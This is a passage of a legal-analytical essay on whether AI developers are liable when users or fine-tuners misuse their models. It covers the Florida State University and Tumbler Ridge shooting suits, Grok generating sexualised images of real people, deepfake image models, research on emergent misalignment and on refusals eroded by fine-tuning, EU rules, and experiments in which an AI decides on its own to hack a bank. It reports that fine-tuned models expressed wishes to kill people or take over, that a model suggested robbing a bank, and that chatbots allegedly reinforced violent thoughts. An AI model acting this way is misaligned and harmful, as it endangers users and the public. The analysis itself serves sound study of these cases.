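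IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention* reports OpenAI's public response. A spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual replies with information anyone could find on the internet, and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. The point about availability is a version of the argument that someone else would have supplied the information. It bears less on causation than on whether giving the answers was careless, since withholding facts that any search engine returns might have prevented very little.

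In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

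Under the strict autonomy doctrine, OpenAI would not need to show that it was ignorant. If the prosecutors are right, an adult planned a murder without being forced, and his choice would clear the company regardless of what it knew. Ignorance is a defence only under the rival view, which holds a company responsible for misuse it should have foreseen. Lawyers usually plead every argument they have, though, so one should not read too much into a claim of ignorance.

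The two sides also disagree about how to describe what OpenAI had to foresee, as the parties in the voice case would. Joshi said in a statement that "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before. She means that some user would carry out an attack, whereas OpenAI is referring to this particular attack. To address the narrower description, her complaint, which CyberScoop quotes, alleges that ChatGPT could recall earlier conversations with Ikner, and that his hundreds of chats, taken together, gave reason to think he had a plan that might involve his own university.

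The hard part of that argument is showing that the developer "knew". The voice lab received no information about the fraudster. OpenAI had Ikner's messages on its servers, but nothing in the public allegations suggests that any employee had read them. Joshi is in effect arguing that OpenAI should have been monitoring the messages.

How reasonable that is depends on how many honest people a search would wrongly flag. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand would produce about a million false alarms, or roughly 10,000 for each attacker it finds. Novelists, hunters and worried parents would make up much of that million. The company couldn't send all those names to the police, but it could use the filter to choose which accounts its staff read, or to make the model respond more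 cautiously to those users. With these invented figures, a duty to notice looks more reasonable than a duty to report.

The claimants also argue, more simply, that ChatGPT should not have given the answers at all. Refusing would not have required OpenAI to know who was asking, because a model can refuse a question based on its content or on what the same user asked earlier.

Only Moore's first and third conditions for breaking the causal chain leave much room for dispute. One of the suits alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, which would be relevant to the motive, and OpenAI denies it. Joshi's complaint also alleges, without yet offering proof, that Ikner was consulting ChatGPT in a university car park on the day of the shooting. That would bring the company's conduct closer in time to the crime, but the answers came before the attack, and he could have ignored them.

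The state of Florida is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting, and in June 2026 it sued the company under the state's consumer protection law. In the complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of pursuing growth despite knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous. A claim about misleading customers may not require proof that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so the gunman's choice matters less to that claim. The only notable ruling in the suit sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

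### An attacker whose account staff had reviewed

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. People at OpenAI had read some of what she had written.

OpenAI accepts that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, which handles its public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's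 chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part in the decision.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who were at the school followed in September. British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province's main allegation is that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation.

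OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company's lawyers say that the shooting involves British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. They are arguing about where to hold the trial, but a defendant who wanted to divide the fault would start with the same list of others who might have prevented the attack.

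The company also denies that it had any duty to report her. A less redacted version of its motion became public in December, and IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the argument. Psychotherapists have a special duty to warn when a patient makes a clear threat against a particular person, but OpenAI says chatbot developers have no such duty.

The claimants can make some argument under each of the usual exceptions to the rule that there is no liability for failing to act: a special relationship, an undertaking to help, and having created the danger.

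The best-known example of a special relationship is the one between therapist and patient. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the threat, while OpenAI's staff had only text from one of a vast number of users. That difference matters less if the investigators concluded that the threat was credible, because they had then made the judgement a therapist would make.

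Another current suit fits *Tarasoff* better, because the user allegedly named his targets. A woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity involving mass-casualty weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that the company then failed to warn the people named in his chats or suspend his access.

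The argument from an undertaking is weaker, at least on the public record. OpenAI said in a blog post that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it published that post in April 2026, after the shooting. The province relies on earlier assurances. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province's lawyers allege that the company had "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe". Such general assurances fall short of a promise to call the police about a particular customer.

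Holding a company liable because it reviewed an account could also discourage companies from reviewing accounts. A firm with no investigators would have had nothing to report, so it would escape liability under a rule that punished only known dangers. Courts could avoid this by asking what a careful company would have found, which is the approach Joshi needs in the Florida case.

Under the remaining exception, the claimants argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old gravely wounded in the shooting, alleges that GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". They call the attack "an entirely foreseeable result" of that design (Michigan Public, 2026).

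OpenAI replies that the claimants have quoted the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The claimants also say that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI answers that she disliked the new version, said she would use other AI tools, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. If OpenAI is right, another company's system may also have contributed.

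The refusals help OpenAI against the charge that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they help less on the question of what the company should have noticed. She triggered 1,800 refusals by repeatedly asking for things the model was trained to withhold, and a careful company might be expected to spot that even on an account it did not know was hers.

The province must also prove causation. It claims in its filing that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", but to win it will ordinarily have to show that the call probably *would* have prevented it. That depends on what the police would have done about a report of disturbing messages in June 2025, whether they would have removed any guns, and whether the user would still have had none eight months later. As in the case of the sailor who drowned without a life preserver, the NESS test cannot supply these missing facts. *British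 Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (kylaleelawyer, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, describes the legal theory as new and the obstacles as real.

Some claimants go further and accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. That claim looks difficult to establish under a standard like the one in *Taamneh*. OpenAI knew much more about this user than Twitter knew about any particular attacker, but it had removed her from the service, which weighs against the claim that it joined in her plan.

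No judge has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report her or whether its silence caused the deaths. In the most recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the conversations, apart from material such as tactical advice. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley said a "central issue" was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had described herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. This was not a finding about causation, but it bears on two of Moore's conditions, since a troubled minor may be less than fully responsible, and a system that fed her fantasies may have supplied part of the motive.

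### A service that makes the harmful material itself

In early January 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the person in it. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is close to the autonomy doctrine, because it treats the person who typed the request as the one who committed the act. xAI then limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers, and within days said that it had blocked such edits of real people. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations that month. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, alleging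 that users had made sexualised images of her and that Grok was a dangerously designed product.

These users meet most of Moore's conditions more easily than anyone in the other cases. They were not deluded, and nobody suggests that conversations with Grok made them want the pictures. Most were presumably adults, and many plainly meant to humiliate someone.

The dispute is over the first condition, that the later act comes after the defendant's. Here the user asked for a picture, then xAI's system made it on the company's own servers and X published it. The users intervened after the company acted if its relevant conduct is the decision to release the tool. But if the relevant conduct is running the service, the company was acting at the same time as the user and looks more like a joint cause.

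The second description seems more accurate for a hosted service. A knife maker no longer has the knife when someone misuses it, whereas xAI was more like a workshop that cuts whatever customers order. Nobody would clear a human forger because a customer had asked for the forgery. A defender of xAI can answer that a forger knows what he is making, while no xAI employee looked at these requests individually.

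That answer gets weaker with time. On the first day the company could perhaps say that it had not expected the requests, although fake nude images were already a notorious use of image models. After several days of public complaints, it knew what users were doing and could have switched the feature off. Leaving it on was then the company's own free and informed decision, whatever the users intended.

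### What each position predicts

The four positions lead to the same conclusion in some of these cases and to sharply different conclusions in others. The table assumes the claimants can prove their main allegations.

| Case | Last free wrongdoer alone | Foreseeable misuse | Shares | Best placed to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose motive came from the system | The company can be responsible, because the choice was not fully free | The company is responsible if a careless design made this kind of harm likely | A large share for the company, smaller if the user was already at risk or had the motive | The company, since liability cannot deter someone who is deluded or in despair |
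| Florida State University | The gunman alone | The company only if careful monitoring or better refusals would have mattered | Nearly all to the gunman | The company only if it could detect such plans without too many false alarms |
| Tumbler Ridge | The attacker alone, unless the system shaped her will | The company, if it had a duty to act and a report would have worked | Mostly the attacker, with shares for the company and perhaps for public bodies | The company or the police, since a report costs very little |
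| Grok | The users alone, unless the company was a co-causer | The company, because this was an obvious risk of the tool | Shares for both, with the company's growing each day it waited | The company, which could stop every user at once |

The comparison between the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge cases poses the most difficult problem for the autonomy doctrine. Apart from the claims that ChatGPT encouraged either attacker, the main difference is that OpenAI's staff had reviewed one attacker's account and apparently not the other's. Under Glanville Williams's strict principle, this difference is irrelevant. Many people will find that hard to accept. The UK Taskforce evidently would too, since it allows an exception for a party that could and should have prevented the misuse.

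A supporter of the strict principle can reasonably argue that failing to report a stranger is not the same as causing what she does, and that if society wants companies to report threats, a legislature should require it and set the threshold. A statute could also be better than a jury's verdict after a massacre at protecting users' privacy and giving companies a clear rule. But this approach leaves existing victims with no claim.

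The economic view has the opposite weakness. It depends heavily on what the company could have prevented and very little on where the motive came from. If the same precaution would have stopped both, it treats a chatbot that feeds a delusion much like one that answers a murderer's factual questions. Most people think the first is worse. The view based on foreseeable misuse can account for that, because a system that tends to feed delusions adds to the risk that dangerous people already pose.

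Apportionment protects the company less than the table suggests. Even if a jury put 95 per cent of the fault for a shooting on the gunman, the company could owe the whole award in a state that follows the *Restatement*'s rule on failing to guard against an intentional wrong.

A claimant who proves that the system gave the user a motive has a good case under all of these views, which is probably why claimants allege it even in suits over planned attacks. Most of the proof is in the chat logs. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the Tumbler Ridge records when the province asked, so the December order to unseal them may affect the outcome more than its subject suggests. When a user runs an altered copy of a model on his own computer, the developer has no log to disclose.

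## Does a fine-tuner break the chain between developer and harm?

In all of those lawsuits, one company trained and ran the model. In the voice case, the hobbyist's work came between the lab's release and the fraud, so the lab might argue that he ended its responsibility before the fraudster did anything.

Under the strict autonomy doctrine, a developer whose model is used for fraud does not need to argue that the fine-tuner broke the chain, because the fraudster's free choice already clears everyone before him. The fine-tuner matters more when the last person in the chain is innocent. Suppose an ordinary customer asks an altered chatbot about a medicine and gets a dangerous answer. The customer has misused nothing, so only the fine-tuner's free act could clear the developer.

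Whether a fine-tuner breaks the chain between developer and harm depends on what the fine-tuner knew and wanted. One hobbyist shares his version of a model on a fraudsters' forum because he wants frauds to succeed. Another merely dislikes restrictions and does not care who downloads his version. An audiobook company retrains a lab's voice model to read novels with more feeling, and does not notice that the model has also become more likely to comply with requests to impersonate people.

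### Deepfake models on public sites

Image models offer some evidence about fine-tuners who want to cause harm or do not care whether they do. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a site where people share image models, for variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These variants almost always produce realistic pictures of a real, identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022.

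The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent. Some of the people were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The uploaders' intentions are harder to determine. About 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy", but very few had an openly pornographic tag. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders hid their purpose because Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people. One uploader wrote that explicit training images had made the model's pictures mostly explicit. Others asked users not to make such pictures, but did not describe taking any steps to prevent it. Profit was probably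 not the main motive, since tips for all these models totalled roughly $1,500.

The 2,804 uploaders ranged from one account with 975 models to nearly 1,400 accounts with one each. Most of them knew whom their models would depict. Someone who trains a model on one woman's photographs has chosen her as its subject, whereas the hobbyist had never heard of the pensioner.

An uploader who wants people to make sexual images of a woman cannot easily use their free choice as a defence, given Moore's maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. An uploader who is indifferent to whether people make them has a better defence under the autonomy doctrine, but not under the foresight view, because sexual misuse is an obvious risk.

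Under the autonomy doctrine, an uploader who wants the harm breaks the causal chain between the original image model's developer and that harm, because he acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge. An indifferent uploader is reckless, and under Moore's conditions recklessness only sometimes breaks the chain. But the user who makes the image usually intends the wrong, which clears the developer in this case too.

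### Should open-weight developers answer for other people's versions?

On the foresight view, these variants count against later developers more than earlier ones. When Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, people had been uploading celebrity variants of other models to Civitai for almost two years. By that December, 44 per cent of the new Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the site were deepfake models. A developer that releases an open image model now has good reason to expect such variants.

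But foresight alone does not make a developer careless, and it is unclear what precaution would have worked. Hawkins and colleagues suggest filtering sexual material out of the original training data, adding stronger filters and watermarking the output. They accept that these measures have limited effect because people can easily fine-tune a model on their own computers. The remaining option is to withhold the weights, which would also deprive illustrators and animators of the model.

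The sites that host the variants may be better placed to act. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse material, so it can evidently screen uploads when it chooses to. It could also ban the few accounts that upload hundreds of deepfake models. Uploaders could still share their models privately, but casual users would have much more trouble finding them.

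### Narrow training that produced broad harm

The audiobook company is in a different position because it does not know that it has damaged anything. Research since 2025 shows that a company can cause such damage unknowingly.

That year, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The altered model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. A version trained on secure code did not show it.

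How often the model misbehaved depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, which is worrying because a company is less likely to notice subtle errors in its data.

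But these researchers created the bad data on purpose. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. With ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company is therefore less likely to cause the effect by accident than the headline experiment suggests.

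Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice, then compared it with the same model trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences and a ten-point scale. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. Three others became misaligned in one run. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training earlier would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

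The effect is real, but a single percentage is a poor guide to what a particular altered model will do. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples could reverse it, but in Rao and colleagues' experiments, apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways.

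### Refusals lost through ordinary fine-tuning

A misaligned model may harm a user who asked for nothing wrong, whereas a model that has only lost some of its refusals becomes more useful to people who want to cause harm. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new training data is harmless.

*SafeGene* (2026) reports that, across five model families, the average success rate of harmful requests rose from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two small models, though less than training on harmful data did.

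Studies conflict on whether medical fine-tuning makes models less safe. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), UltraMedical, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3.1, scored 61.2 for unsafe responses, against 1.6 for the original, while another medical version scored only 4.8. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) also reports that two sizes of Qwen3 had lower safety scores in Japanese conversations after medical training. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall change. Seven of the 14 did better, and the UltraMedical versions of Llama were consistently among them.

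So a fine-tuned model can appear much more dangerous on one set of tests and safer on another. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models, likewise reports that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in some cases but not others. All this work concerns language models, so the audiobook company's voice model might behave differently.

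### Why the audiobook company does not clear the lab

The audiobook company freely and deliberately retrained the model to change how it read novels, but did not know that this also weakened the model's refusals. It therefore lacked the full knowledge that Glanville Williams required, and negligence alone does not meet Moore's conditions. So the company's work does not break the chain, even on the view most favourable to developers. If a fraudster then uses the company's version, his choice still clears both the company and the lab on that view.

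The lab could reply that the company knew it was altering a complicated system and chose not to test the result. The company may well have been careless, and a court might make it pay a share of the damages. But under the autonomy doctrine, responsibility passes only to people who choose a harm or at least knowingly risk it. If a nurse gives a patient poison from a mislabelled bottle, whoever mislabelled it is still responsible, even if she should have looked more closely.

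Even if the chain is unbroken, the developer is liable only if someone shows that it was careless. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), argue that the original developer generally should not be held responsible for risks that arise only from how somebody else adapts or applies its model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. That exception would cover a developer that knew its model's refusals were likely to fail after harmless retraining and told nobody.

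They also suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same tests on both versions. If only the altered model misbehaves, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the fine-tuner. This is useful evidence that the fine-tuner's work made a difference, but it does not rule out that the developer's work did too. If any further training would make a model stop refusing harmful requests, the original could still pass the tests, and its fragility could still be a NESS cause of the harm.

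### Does publishing the research make people more answerable?

A company that fine-tuned a model in 2022 had little reason to expect emergent misalignment, but many studies now describe the danger, and a company can check for it by asking the model the same questions before and after training. Schreiber and Goldstein say that their findings turn emergent misalignment from an unforeseen risk into "an avoidable training artifact". Skipping such an easy test looks more careless as more studies are published.

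Even a fine-tuner who has read all the research does not know what will happen to a particular model. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and half of the 14 medical models became safer. The research therefore supports a duty to test more than an assumption of guilty knowledge. But if the audiobook company ran the test, saw that the refusals had weakened and published its version anyway, it would be reckless and in much the same position as the indifferent hobbyist.

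Developers can also read the research, and a lab could fine-tune its own model on a few ordinary tasks before release and publish how the refusals changed. Such a warning would be evidence that the lab took care, and a fine-tuner who ignored it would be acting with more knowledge. But a sentence in a technical document should not fully excuse a lab that knows hardly anyone reads it.

Better forecasting of how fine-tuning changes a model would raise the standard for both developers and fine-tuners. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that internal signals from a model before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its alignment afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses 32 datasets to test whether people could forecast the damage by examining the training data. But Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified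 General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that can bound in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will exist soon.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act, a business becomes the provider (the Act's word for developer) of a high-risk AI system, and takes over the original provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same applies if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring.

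The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system. This resembles a break in the chain, but it concerns duties under the Act, not compensation. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must still supply documentation and technical access and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

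The EU has postponed these high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June 2026 that officials were still writing guidelines on substantial modification.

A different rule applies to general-purpose models. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a fine-tuner as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties mostly concern the modification.

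The European Commission's reasoning is partly about foresight. It expects this much extra training to change a model significantly. For the most capable models, it says the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will change the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuners will fall below the threshold and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

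### A worked example

The Commission gives this approximation for the computation needed to train some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1, with its 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, D was 2.7 million, and so:

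C ≈ 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (2.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

A fine-tuner who cannot find out or estimate the computation used to train the original model uses one of two fixed thresholds instead. The lower one is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The insecure-code training used about 3,000 times less than that. The true gap is probably larger, because DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Yet the model scored 3 to 4.5 points worse on the ten-point scale after this training than after training on secure code.

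A library could also cross the threshold by training a model on digitised newspapers for long enough, without making the model any more dangerous. Under the NESS test, a small change can be as necessary as a large one. Many of the deepfake variants on Civitai needed only about 20 photographs and a home computer.

The Commission wanted a simple rule about who must file documents and manage risks, and it calls its computation threshold only indicative. Pacchiardi and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's research centre, describe computation as an easy substitute for testing how a model's behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computation threshold with a structured search for risks that the modification might introduce or increase. This combined test would cover the hobbyist, whose hour of training used very little computation but removed the relevant safeguard.

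### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to a causal test. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Anyone who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the product counts as a manufacturer too. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect.

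The Directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software might cover many of the deepfake uploaders as well as the hobbyists. It would not cover the audiobook company if the company published its version as part of its business.

Because of the reference to foresight, the audiobook company's change might not count as substantial if the lab's risk assessment had predicted that ordinary retraining would weaken the refusals. The lab would then be the only manufacturer. That could tempt developers to leave known risks out of their assessments, but leaving them out is also risky. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time, and the published research makes that very hard to prove, whether or not the lab has read it.

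A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This may not protect an open-weight developer from claims about other people's versions of its model. The defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes one the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and open-weight licences commonly allow anyone to modify the model.

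No court appears to have decided whether such a general permission counts as consent to a particular change. A developer could argue that it does not, since the developer never learns of most changes. The developer could also forbid users to remove the refusals, which would help it defend against claims over the hobbyists' versions. That ban would help much less with the audiobook company, which did only the kind of retraining the licence was meant to allow.

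## Whom ordinary people judge to be the cause

If the pensioner sued the lab in an American court, a jury might well decide whether the lab's release was a proximate cause of the loss. The judge would explain the legal test, but most jurors would still rely on the everyday sense of the word "cause". English civil cases rarely have juries, but English judges often say they settle such questions by common sense. In a 1942 shipping case, one judge said that the law should understand causation as "the man in the street" would.

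Hart and Honoré thought that when courts treat a free, deliberate and informed act as breaking the causal chain, they follow a principle that ordinary people already use outside the law. This is a claim about how people think, so experiments can test it. If most people still regard a careless developer as a cause after a criminal has chosen to misuse its model, the doctrine would lose one of its main supports, though the arguments from respect for choice and from the freedom to supply useful things would remain.

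### What earlier experiments found

Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that Hart and Honoré asked a good question but used a poor method, because their only evidence was their own sense of how people use English. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton dismissed judges' appeals to common sense as "an empty slogan" and said that Hart and Honoré's idea of a voluntary act departed from ordinary usage. Summers points out that she had no evidence about ordinary usage either. Psychologists have been collecting such evidence since the late 1980s, and Summers thinks lawyers should use it before dismissing judges' appeals to common sense as empty. Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, likewise thought there was a strong case that law and everyday life share a concept of causation, but found Hart and Honoré's account of it unacceptable as it stood.

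Their account has two main principles. People tend to pick out whatever was abnormal, so they say that a short circuit caused a fire and ignore the oxygen. They also give special weight to a voluntary human act, even a predictable one.

John McClure and colleagues tested the principle about voluntary acts with a story from Hart and Honoré's book. Someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, another person deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down. In another version, the wind revives the flames. Participants rated the person who poured the petrol as more of a cause than the wind, as Hart and Honoré had predicted.

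That result supports only part of the claim. Hart and Honoré also said that the person with the petrol displaces the smoker as the cause, but participants who gave one person a high rating may still have considered the other a cause.

People also give more causal weight to someone who breaks a rule. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described a university department where assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not, although both usually do. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants agreed that the professor had caused the problem (2.2) and disagreed that the assistant had (−1.2). Only 18 people took part, but Summers cites numerous later studies with the same result. This result is a problem for the strict autonomy doctrine, because a careless developer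 has broken a rule too.

When Summers wrote, nobody had tested whether panic, pressure or a legal duty makes people see an act as less of a cause, so there was no experimental evidence for the requirement in Hart and Honoré's formula that the act be "free". Studies of whether the later person must intend the harm had produced conflicting results.

### Can common sense be consistent and still unjust?

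Knowing how people judge causes does not tell a court how it ought to judge them. Hart and Honoré agreed, and added that people who thoroughly understood everyday ideas about causation might no longer want them to dominate legal judgements. Summers likewise uses the theory to explain what judges do, not to justify it. Justifying it requires a further premise, such as William Lucy's view that the law should follow common sense whenever it can. That premise has some appeal because people find it easier to predict and accept rules that match their own judgements, but it has much less where those judgements are biased.

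There is good evidence that irrelevant rules sometimes affect people's judgments of causation. *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* (Güver and Kneer, 2022) reports two experiments with 593 people, in which breaking a rule made someone seem more of a cause even when the rule was silly or had nothing to do with the harm. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* reports the same effect in five further experiments with 2,688 people. Suppose a hobbyist published a model that someone else used for fraud, and he had used capitals in the file name when the site required lower case. These findings suggest that jurors might regard him as more of a cause of the fraud because of the capitals, even though they are no reason to make him pay for it.

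Some psychologists, including Mark Alicke, think people often decide whom to blame and then rate that person as more of a cause, without noticing that blame affected the rating, though others disagree. Summers warns that if Alicke is right, a witness's likeability or past convictions could affect a finding about causation. A juror's dislike of large technology companies could also affect it.

Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained*, think the experiments could help reconcile those who say proximate cause is about causation with those who say it is about responsibility. If everyday judgements of cause already include moral ones, a juror can follow common sense and make a moral judgement at the same time. But then jurors' judgement that the fraudster is "the cause" cannot settle whether the lab deserves to escape liability, because it may already depend on what they think each party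 deserves.

### A bank hack with a user and an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran the experiments closest to AI misuse, described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They recruited people online in Britain and the United States and told them about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI system. The system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

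In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and that it had decided by itself to hack the bank. They rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and Brown's at 42. They also blamed the AI more than Brown, 78 to 45.

A study of about 160 people varied which choices Brown made and which the AI made. In one version, Brown was malicious and told the AI to hack the bank. The second repeated the original story. In the third, the AI chose even the goal of getting money, because it wanted influence. Another 160 people then read stories with the roles reversed, in which the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

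| Story | Causal rating of Brown | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 84 | 56 |
| The AI tells Brown to make money, and he chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

When one party left the method open, participants gave the higher rating to whoever chose the crime. This fits Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice, though participants also applied it to a machine. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference.

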